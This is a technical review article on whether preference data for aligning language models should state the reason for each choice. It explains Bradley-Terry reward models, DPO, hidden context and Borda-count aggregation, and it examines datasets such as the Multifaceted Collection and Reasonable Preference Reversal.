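# Stating Preferences in Training Data or Leaving Them Implicit: Evidence from Language Model Alignment

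## What does it mean to state a preference in training data, or to leave it implicit?

Preference data record which response to a request was judged better. Developers of large language models use these data to shape how a model answers. A typical record contains a request, two responses and a mark on the one chosen by an annotator, who may be a person or, often, another model. The reason for the choice is usually missing. Some researchers have therefore proposed adding a written description of what a good response should be like, so that the model receives it as input during training and doesn't have to guess it from the choices. Whether this teaches a model more is an empirical question.

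### From a raw model to a preference pair

A language model fresh from pretraining continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then continued with text about state governors, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers by making each successive piece more probable. Developers normally leave the request out of the calculation, so the model learns to answer requests but not to write them. A preference stated before the answer is treated the same way, and becomes a condition under which the model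 learns to respond.

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write a good answer, but judging between two answers is often easier. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used both written answers and human judgments to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts, including some from users. For a set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. Any two outputs in a ranking give a preference pair, which is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response.

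Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model on the comparisons: a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to predict which response people would prefer. To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly rely on a formula that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general (it serves equally well for ranking sports teams). Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The probability that an annotator picks the first response is

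$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference counts. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward of 4 has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data, with $y_w$ for the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ for the rejected one.

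In the last step Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with a high reward, a procedure that involves several models at once and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, trains the language model on the pairs directly. It first gives each response a score, which measures how much more probable the response has become than it was before this training:

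$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The loss then compares the scores of the chosen and the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to a whole response. The term $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference.

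The formula is Bradley-Terry again, with the score $s_\theta$, which can also be written $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, in the place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning here, a high reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference. For any reward function the best model under that aim has a known form: $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

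$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would be infeasible because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is then about 0.14, the predicted chance of the recorded choice has risen from 50% to 53%, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63.

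### The same record, written twice

In all of these formulas, the annotator's reasons can enter only through the prompt $x$, so if the prompt does not determine which response is better, nothing else in the record does.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, use a programming request that shows the difficulty. Somebody wants a Python function that takes two strings and reports which is longer. The paper observes that for a coding problem one person may prefer a response made of code and another a response that explains the concepts. So take two responses. Response A is the bare function:

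`def first_is_longer(s, t): return len(s) > len(t)`

Response B is the same function with a paragraph of explanation: `len` counts the characters in a string, the `>` sign compares the two counts and yields true or false, and two strings of equal length therefore give false. One reader wants code to paste, the other is learning to program. Their choices give these records:

| Form of record | Context | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
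|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, reader who wants code | (none) | Function for the longer string | A | B |
| Implicit, reader who is learning | (none) | Function for the longer string | B | A |
| Stated, reader who wants code | "Give working code and nothing else." | Function for the longer string | A | B |
| Stated, reader who is learning | "Explain the idea behind the code." | Function for the longer string | B | A |

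The two implicit records contradict each other. A reward model trained on equal numbers of both can do no better than give A and B the same score and predict that each is equally likely to be preferred, even though each reader had a definite preference. Each choice depended on a hidden context, something the annotator had in mind that the data doesn't record. With the context $z$ added, the reward becomes $r((x,z),y)$, which can be higher for A under one context and higher for B under the other without contradiction. The Bradley-Terry formula and the DPO loss stay the same, except that $(x,z)$ replaces $x$.

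Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe this in terms of user intent in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. A response's value depends on the user's intent, which a prompt specifies only partly. An annotator who sees only the prompt has to infer the rest before choosing. Adding context narrows the range of possible intents, and when it changes which response is better, they call this a preference reversal.

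Many preferences never reverse. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances. Both readers should reject a function that returns the shorter string when asked for the longer one, so a sentence about their tastes adds very little. Stating preferences should matter most in datasets with a high proportion of non-basic judgements, which can't be inferred from a dataset's size.

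A context can also be too specific. Pitis and colleagues consider the limiting case of a context that simply names the preferred response. Predicting the choice is then trivial, but whoever supplies the context must first work out the whole answer. A useful statement is specific enough to decide between A and B but general enough that someone could write it before seeing either.

### Where the preference goes, and who gets to see it

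Chat models receive their input in a fixed template with a place for each kind of text. A system message is text placed before the user's request that specifies how the model should respond. Lambert's example is an instruction for a friendly chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate. The developer of an application usually writes the system message, and it applies to the whole conversation. Lee and colleagues state preferences in system messages, and their training set, the Multifaceted Collection, contains about 197,000 of them. Their system message for the string request is more detailed than the one-line messages in the table. It describes a Python mentor whose audience understands basic programming, who shows several ways to solve a problem and who follows a code of ethics.

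The same words could go into the user's turn, next to the request. This may make little difference to the model, because the template that Lee and colleagues used puts the system message and the request between the same two markers, separated by a line break. The system message is more practical because it can be reused across requests. A preference for bare code applies to any coding problem, and software can insert it automatically so the user doesn't have to repeat it. Pitis and colleagues vary how they word the context more than where they put it. They write contexts as a one-sentence criterion, a short scenario about the person asking, or a user profile meant to cover many different requests, and they treat a system prompt as another kind of context.

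A preference can also go into a rubric, a list of criteria for grading responses. The grader is often a model judge, a language model prompted to score or compare other models' responses. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, a well-known chat evaluation. The judge gets the user's question and two responses, with instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to favour a response for its length or for coming first. It writes a short explanation, then picks a response or declares a tie. Other judges grade one response at a time. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo score each response from 1 to 5 three times and averaged the scores, using test requests that came with their own scoring rubrics. GPT-4 Turbo had also written the responses used to train their model, so its preferences shaped both the training data and the scores.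 A model judge's scores vary from run to run, and Lambert mentions a common remedy, turning off random sampling in the judge's output.

A preference is stated, in the sense that matters for training, only when the text expressing it is in the input of the model being trained. For a reward model, that input is the text it scores, and for a language model, it is the prompt. Suppose a developer has a judge label thousands of pairs using the MT-Bench instructions, then runs DPO on the bare prompts and the chosen and rejected responses. The judge's input included written criteria, but the trained model's input does not, so for that model the preference is as implicit as if a human had picked the winners without explaining why.

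### Four uses of the word "implicit"

The literature on language models uses "implicit" for several unrelated things, and a search for evidence on stated preferences turns up all of them. Here, a preference is implicit if it shows only in which response somebody chose. Lee and colleagues describe preferences as only latent in a pair of chosen and rejected responses, and they call for making the rationale explicit to the model.

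A preference can also be implicit in behaviour. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, call clicks, copies and skips implicit feedback because users produce them without meaning to rate anything. Under this definition, ratings and pairwise comparisons are explicit feedback, so a preference pair with no reason attached is explicit for them but implicit for Lee and colleagues. In the paper's model, a user copies a response only if they like it and are also disposed to copy things. Someone who reads the explanation of `len`, understands it and closes the window therefore leaves no sign of being satisfied. A written criterion would not fix this, because the problem is a missing label.

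"Implicit" and "explicit" can also describe how a reward is computed, which is separate from whether the training data states a preference. Rafailov and colleagues call the reward in DPO implicit because $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as the reward without a separate model to compute it. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) contrasts this with an "explicit preference model", a separate reward model trained on the same pairs. In the paper's controlled experiments, the separate model judged generated responses more accurately. That result is not evidence for stating preferences, because the criterion behind the choices could be absent from the data in both arms. Either kind of reward can be used with stated or unstated preferences. Lee and colleagues ran DPO on pairs with stated preferences,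 while Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on comparisons without them.

Finally, users leave things unsaid. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish explicit intentions, such as following an instruction, from implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding harm, which users rarely type out. Users may also leave out their tastes. Someone who has asked for shorter answers in three conversations this week may not ask again in the fourth. Lee and colleagues leave the problem of turning earlier conversations into a suitable system message to future work. The problem matters for stated preferences because, when nobody has written a preference down, someone or something has to infer it before it can be stated.

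### Two places where a statement could help

A preference can be stated during training, during use, or both. A user who types "just the code, please" to an off-the-shelf assistant is stating a preference during use, whatever the training data contained. This does not always work. Lee and colleagues report that in their early experiments, open models of the time, unlike proprietary ones, did not adapt to a user's preference written in the system message. They guessed that these models had always trained with the same generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and so had little practice adjusting to a new one. If they are right, stating preferences in training data helps mainly by teaching models to follow preferences stated later.

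Stated preferences could also help in a second way. A model that can attribute a choice to its written reason might learn more from the same choices, and the benefit could appear even when nobody states a preference at the time of use. The model would then learn from the learner's record in the table that explanations suit learners, whereas without the stated preference it would learn only that this explanation was chosen once.

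If an experiment adds contexts to both the training data and the test, its results can't separate these effects. Researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed. Lee and colleagues trained versions of one model with and without varied system messages, and in another test they withheld the messages from models that were already trained. Pitis and colleagues used a reward model to score pairs with and without context, both before and after training it on contexts. Differences in the responses can also affect the results, because a dataset with stated preferences tends to contain responses written to suit them. A model might improve because it has seen more varied answers, even if the preferences were left unstated.

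## What does a model learn when the reason for each choice is missing?

In the programming example, the two kinds of reader were equal in number, so their preferences cancelled out. In most datasets, one group is larger or cares more, and training then settles the conflict by a rule that the developer did not choose.

### Hidden context and disagreement between annotators

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects an annotator's choice, including personal taste, but is not part of the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is the obvious example, because developers pool everyone's choices anonymously. The labelling instructions can also be hidden. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons that people made for helpfulness with others that they made for harmlessness, and a model trained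 on both receives no indication of which is which. The definition also covers random errors of judgement, which no written preference could explain.

Pitis and colleagues think that many comparisons, perhaps most, call for what Sen would call a non-basic judgement, one that further information could reverse. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better etiquette advice on where the user lives. As a sign of the problem, they cite agreement rates between human annotators as low as about 65% in two evaluation projects, AlpacaEval and the study behind MT-Bench.

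Agreement of 65% between annotators is poor, since coin tosses would give 50%, but it can have different causes. If annotators split 77 to 23 on every pair, two of them drawn at random would agree about 65% of the time. They would also agree 65% of the time if 30% of the pairs had an obvious winner and everyone guessed on the rest. Stating preferences could help when groups of annotators prefer different things, but not when annotators are guessing.

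Some disagreements between annotators have reasons behind them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies the causes of disagreement in 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets. Annotators differed over length, formatting and matters of taste, and over whose background and goals a response should suit. They also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better. A sentence written in advance, such as "keep it short" for disputes over length, could settle many of these disagreements.

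*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that other choices reflect a weak preference or none at all. An annotator may hold a stable preference, form a weak one only when asked, or have none. An annotator with no preference still has to pick a response, and any reason attached to that choice would presumably be made up.

People may also find several answers acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if one means the formation of Malaysia. In the study, each of 107 prompts had three responses, which three of the 20 Malaysian participants marked as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three participants, so picking a single winner would discard another answer with majority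 support. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses independently and at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same criterion. Their written justifications gave coherent local and cultural reasons for some of the discarded answers, but the 79% alone is not evidence of groups with opposed preferences.

Annotators can still disagree when they have a written criterion. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, every comparison comes with one. The team dropped 15% of its samples because the annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not agree on a winner, and another 23% because the criterion was too vague or too specific. Agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.701, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

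### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose a developer pools the choices anyway. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another candidate response:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'} P(y \succ y' \mid x).$$

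Here $n$ is the number of candidate responses to the prompt $x$, and $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the share of the pooled choices between $y$ and $y'$ that go to $y$. A response scores one half against itself, as in a tie.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When training has minimised the Bradley-Terry loss, no small change to the reward of any single response can lower it further. The derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ is therefore zero, which works out as

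$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \mathrm{BC}(y).$$

The left side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the win rate in the data. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, the left side increases with $r(y)$. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward.

The proof that pooling produces Borda count assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each response any score. The last assumption fails in practice because one network scores every response, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that training a simple linear reward model can reverse even a preference that every annotator shares.

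DPO skips the separate reward model but doesn't avoid the problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also raises the probability of responses in order of their Borda count, so a response's score depends on the other responses it is compared with. In one of the paper's examples, two equally large groups of users disagree about two responses, and a third response is rarely sampled. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two, although no user has changed their mind. Collecting more data with the same sampling would not help.

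Borda count also tends to favour compromises. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups judging summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the long and short values, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. On average, the long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 and the medium one is worth 1. Yet Borda count ranks the medium summary first, because it beats each of the others in about 50.3% of comparisons, only just over half.

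Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before training, which removes the size of the losing minority from the data. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many one-to-one contests each wins.

### When the majority prefers A and the average favours B

Take two responses, A and B, and measure utility (how much a response is worth to a user) on the same scale as the reward. For 60% of users A is better by 3 units, and for the other 40% B is better by 6. If each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the pooled share of choices for A is

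$$P(A \succ B) = 0.6\,\sigma(3) + 0.4\,\sigma(-6) \approx 0.6 \times 0.953 + 0.4 \times 0.002 \approx 0.57.$$

The reward difference that predicts 57% is $\log(0.573/0.427)$, or about +0.29 in favour of A. Average utility favours B, since $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 6 = -0.6$. The reward model goes wrong because choices barely reflect how strong each preference is. People choose an option with a lead of 3 about 95% of the time and one with a lead of 6 99.8% of the time, so the minority's much stronger preference barely increases how often they choose B.

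If the input states which group the user belongs to, the conflict disappears. The reward model can learn a reward of +3 for one group and −6 for the other, without anyone having to decide whether to count people or add up utilities. Each group then gets the response it prefers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more concrete example with the same structure. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most of these customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on the grant. Average utility would be a better guide here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

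Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only pooled comparisons can recover the order of average utilities in every case. For example, a second population in which every user prefers A by 0.29 would produce the same 57%, but this time A is better on average. The same paper also shows that, under mild conditions, the pooled order matches the average order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently. The variation isn't independent in the 60/40 case, because whatever makes A worse for a user also makes B better.

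Recording who made each choice is a partial remedy that requires no written reasons. In the 60/40 population, a user who picks A once will nearly always pick it again, whereas in the uniform population such a user would pick it again only 57% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish general indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences, but that two comparisons can under mild conditions. Shirali and colleagues approximately correct DPO by matching each comparison with another from the same user.

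### Where the difficulty goes when context is added

Pitis and colleagues offer a more general argument for separating the context from the judgement. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true difference in utility between two responses in context $z$, and let $p_z$ be the probability of that context given the prompt. The model's estimates of these are $\hat\Delta_z$ and $\hat p_z$. An ordinary reward model computes no probabilities of contexts, but for the purposes of the argument Pitis and colleagues assume that it behaves as if it did. Averaging over contexts gives the true difference $\Delta$ and the estimated difference $\hat\Delta$, and the error is the gap between them:

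$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z \big(p_z\,\Delta_z - \hat p_z\,\hat\Delta_z\big).$$

Now add and subtract $p_z\,\hat\Delta_z$ inside the sum. The total stays the same, and the terms regroup:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p_z\,\big(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big) + \sum_z \big(p_z - \hat p_z\big)\,\hat\Delta_z.$$

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p_z\,\big|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big| + \sum_z \big|p_z - \hat p_z\big|\,|\hat\Delta_z|.$$

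The total error is at most the error in judging the responses when the context is given, plus the error in inferring the context, weighted by how much the judgment depends on that context. Suppose a model judges the responses perfectly for both groups in the 60/40 example but estimates that the groups make up 80% and 20% of users. It then calculates a difference of $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$, while the true difference is −0.6. The error of 1.8 comes entirely from inferring the context and equals the bound.

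When the response is for one particular user, a correct statement of that user's context removes the inference error. The error in judging remains, and its size depends on whether the model uses the statement. For a member of the minority, the pooled reward of +0.29 is off by 6.29 units. A model that uses the context well could bring this error close to zero, but a model that doesn't use it would not reduce the error.

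The inequality can't show that stating context gives lower error, because it holds for both good and bad models and a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Suppose a model knows the 60/40 split but overestimates the strength of both preferences, at +4 and −7.5. The bound is then 1.2, but the two mistakes cancel and the model gives the correct estimate of −0.6. A developer who distinguishes no contexts has no inference error by definition, so all the difficulty is in judging responses. Adding contexts moves some of that difficulty to inferring the context. Pitis and colleagues hope this makes the overall problem easier, because there should be fewer contexts to learn than possible responses, but they offer that as a hypothesis.

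### The case for leaving the reasons out

Writing the preference down makes little difference when most people want the same thing, because there is little hidden context to recover. Pitis and colleagues tested several models on Preference Bench, a set of comparisons in which each pair comes with a written criterion but is seldom ambiguous without it. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in 2024, matched 85.4% of the labels without the criterion and 86.0% with it. On RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, it scored 82.4% without added context and 82.1% with it.

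How far that extends depends on the data. Pitis and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label one set of pairs on behalf of five invented users. Without a description of the user, their own reward model agreed with one user's labels 78% of the time and with another's only 31%, so its default preferences mostly matched the first user's and mostly opposed the second's. They built these pairs so that context alone decides the winner, which makes conflicting preferences far more common than in ordinary requests.

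Another argument for implicit data is that people often can't say what they want. Halpern and colleagues note that the judgements behind good behaviour rest on tacit knowledge, and that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they describe it. A choice can therefore carry information that the person making it could not have written in a system message. A developer can use both kinds of data, stating the preferences that people can express and leaving the rest implicit in their choices.

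A reward model can also represent disagreement without words. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of possible utilities for each response. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The probability that one response beats another is $\Phi(m/s)$, where $m$ is the first response's mean minus the second's, $s$ is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of utility values. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the input affects people's judgement of the response.

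They tried this on HH-RLHF, whose hidden context they knew. They measured $r^2$, the share of the variation in utility that the visible text accounts for. The mean-and-deviation version gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined, a drop that revealed the mixture even though the model was given no label for it.

They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so for 25% of the prompts. The rate fell to 13% when they used the version with a fixed list of values and scored each response by a pessimistic estimate (the value at the bottom 1% of its distribution). Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. An ordinary model trained on the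 harmlessness data alone had a rate under 4%, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that one could also train a separate model for each objective and combine them, if someone had recorded which objective each pair was judged on.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues work on these models, using four datasets in which several people judged each comparison, so that a reward model can learn from the share of votes as well as the winner. But a model can learn that people disagree without learning which response to give a particular user. Pitis and colleagues make this objection to distributional models, and the 60/40 example supports it. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, a model that uses a mean and deviation can predict 57% for A only by giving A the higher mean. It may predict a wide spread, but it still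 ranks A first on average and cannot tell which users want B.

### What else the choices pass on

A reward model trained on conflicting pairs may also learn some other feature that happens to predict the winner. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on curating preference data, reports that in initial experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. Writing out the preference behind each pair improved the labels that language models produced and let the team separate conflicting preferences. This is evidence that knowing the reason helps when assembling the data, even if the reason isn't included in the model's input.

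Choices might also carry an annotator's wider outlook. If Americans and Chileans prefer different answers to everyday questions, a model trained on one country's choices could pick up that country's opinions on politics. One group of researchers tested this with PRISM, a public dataset of conversations rated by people in many countries. They took about 600 preference pairs from each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), using only conversations on neutral subjects. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each country's pairs, and compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in the four countries.

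The models showed no reliable sign of having learned their own country's opinions. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models were closer to their own country's opinions than to those of the other countries by about 0.02, while the Chilean and Mexican models were further from their own by 0.03 and 0.02. Every confidence interval included zero. All four models matched American and British opinion better than Chilean or Mexican opinion, which suggests that their views came mostly from pretraining.

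The two models' styles differed slightly on neutral prompts. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. These were the only reliable differences among 22 features. All three were small, and about one feature in 22 would pass such a test by chance. A classifier trying to tell the two models' outputs apart was right 53% of the time, but its results varied too much to distinguish it from guessing. The models had half a billion parameters and were trained on a few hundred pairs per country, so the experiment could have missed a weak effect. It also doesn't show what a larger model would learn from millions of choices.

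## How is a dataset with stated preferences built?

Annotators rarely record why they preferred a response, so a developer who wants stated preferences has to obtain them separately. For the two main datasets of 2024, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write nearly everything, including the preferences and the responses meant to satisfy them. The datasets differ in how closely they link each stated preference to the choice of response, which affects what a model can learn from them.

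### The Multifaceted Collection

Lee and colleagues set two requirements for their training set. The first, "multifacetedness", is that each preference combines several qualities, drawn from a range wide enough to describe very many people. The second, "explicitness", is that the model's input states the reason for the choice in words. A one-line criterion such as "be brief" would meet only the second requirement.

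The team began with 1.27 million requests from five public preference datasets, removed exact duplicates and took a sample of 100,000. Many requests already contained an instruction about role or style, such as answering as if to a five-year-old. To stop these instructions from biasing the new preferences, they searched for phrases such as "you are" and "imagine" and discarded the requests that contained them. That left 65,653 requests, of which 14,779 came from a single collection of coding questions.

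The team then wrote a set of seed preferences by hand. The set has four dimensions (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness), which divide into 18 subdimensions and 107 values. Conciseness, for example, is a subdimension of style, and "concise" and "verbose/lengthy" are two of its values. More than 40 of the values describe tone, including some that few users would request, such as "touchy" and "self-pitying".

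GPT-4 Turbo did the rest in three steps:

1. It read a request along with a random set of seed preferences as examples, and wrote a new preference for each of the four dimensions. It did this three times per request.
2. It turned each set of four preferences into a system message, imitating three examples from a stock of 50 that the team had written.
3. It answered the request once under each system message.

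This produced 196,956 system messages containing nearly 800,000 different values. Lee and colleagues also tried letting GPT-4 Turbo invent preferences without the four dimensions. In the ten samples they examined, the preferences were more specific to the topic but often flawed. A maths problem about apples led to a preference for nutritional benefits, and some preferences for coding problems specified the correct implementation. Ten samples is very few, but the second fault is serious because a system message that gives away the answer does not state a preference.

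### Pairs that nobody compared

Lee and colleagues built preference pairs for DPO and reward modelling by picking one of the three system messages for each request and marking its response as chosen. The rejected response was one GPT-4 Turbo had written for a different system message. For the string function, the chosen response might be the mentor's answer with several methods, and the rejected response might be an answer for a professional who wants a single line.

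The team labeled the responses by assuming that a response suits its own system message better than a response to another message does. No person or model compared the two. The assumption holds if the messages state different preferences and GPT-4 Turbo followed them. To check the first condition, the team measured how much wording the three preference descriptions for a request shared. The overlap was low, averaging 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two descriptions can express the same preference in different words.

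The method also gives reward models a shortcut, because a response written for a system message may repeat its wording, and they can pick the winner by matching words. Lee and colleagues found that their reward model gave high scores to responses that merely paraphrased the system message. Further training on ordinary helpfulness comparisons prevented this.

Other models checked the training set. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, graded 20,000 system messages from 1 to 5. The messages averaged 3.74 for relevance and specificity, with about 31% scoring below 4, and 4.01 for coherence and naturalness. A safety classifier passed 99.2% of the data. Neither check tested whether the responses followed their system messages.

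The best evidence on whether the training responses follow their system messages comes from Multifaceted Bench, the companion test set, which the team built in much the same way. They took 315 requests from five existing benchmarks, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote three new system messages for each, with a reference answer and four scoring rubrics per message. Nine annotators then checked 35 requests each. They judged 70% of the reference answers to be good, while 23.7% answered the request but did not follow the system message, and 6.3% were poor. They also found 22.8% of the rubrics inadequate. The team removed only 24 of the 945 items, so more than a quarter of the reference answers in the final 921 have a fault that an annotator noticed. Only one person checked each item, so some of these judgments may be mistaken. But if GPT-4 Turbo failed to follow system messages as often in the training data,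 about 47,000 of the 197,000 responses there have the same fault.

### Reasonable preference reversals

Pitis and colleagues wanted data in which only the context could determine which response is better. Each prompt in their Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets has two responses and two contexts, and each context favours a different response.

The dataset's prompts come from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Removing those with an explicitly correct answer left 42,000. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo received six categories from a list of 40, such as "Economic Feasibility" and "Humor and Entertainment Value". It wrote two specific criteria, then a response to suit each one. The instructions required two good responses and two criteria that a fair number of reasonable people might adopt. The criteria also could not be direct opposites, so one about brevity might be paired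 with one about accuracy but not one about detail.

GPT-4 Turbo then checked these proposals against five requirements, one at a time. Pitis and colleagues told it that most proposals were invalid and that it should reject doubtful ones. About 32,000 prompts remained. For each surviving criterion, the model wrote a scenario of up to 100 words about someone who would care about the criterion, without mentioning it. The model criticised and revised its draft, and a second filter followed. If either half of a pair failed at any stage, the researchers dropped both. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, about 27% of the prompts they started with.

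In their published sample, the user wants a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Includes verified nutritional facts and history | Considers the economic impact on the food industry |
| Scenario | A student is writing about a food controversy for a nutrition class | A student is analysing a controversial product for a business competition |
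| Response | Covers vitamin C, fibre and the pizza's invention in Canada in the 1960s | Covers wider customer appeal, higher sales and supply chains |

Response A should win under criterion A or scenario A, and response B under criterion B or scenario B.

The sample also has two weaknesses. Despite the rule, the full scenarios come close to naming the criteria. The nutrition student wants credible nutritional information and historical context, and the business student wants to highlight economic benefits, so a model could pick the better response by matching keywords. Also, each response is a single paragraph that ends by describing what the essay will examine, rather than a five-paragraph essay. Because both responses have this fault, it does not affect which one is better, and a reward model can still learn from the comparison. But supervised fine-tuning on the same responses would teach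 a model to write introductions when users ask for essays.

To validate the labels, the researchers themselves judged 100 samples with criteria and 100 with scenarios, without seeing the labels and with the order randomised. They agreed with the dataset on 97% of the criteria samples (95% confidence interval 93.7% to 100%) and 95% of the scenario samples (90.7% to 99.3%). Outside annotators might agree less often. Agreement was also high partly because Pitis and colleagues deliberately favoured clear cases, even though this made the dataset rather easy. A good score on RPR therefore shows that a model uses the context, but doesn't show that it can judge close cases.

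### Why the better response has to change

If the same response is better under every context, a reward model can ignore the context and still do well. RPR prevents this because response A is better under one context and response B is better under the other. As with the two conflicting records for the string function, a reward model that ignores the context can do no better than give A and B equal scores, which results in an average Bradley-Terry loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It can lower this loss only by using the context.

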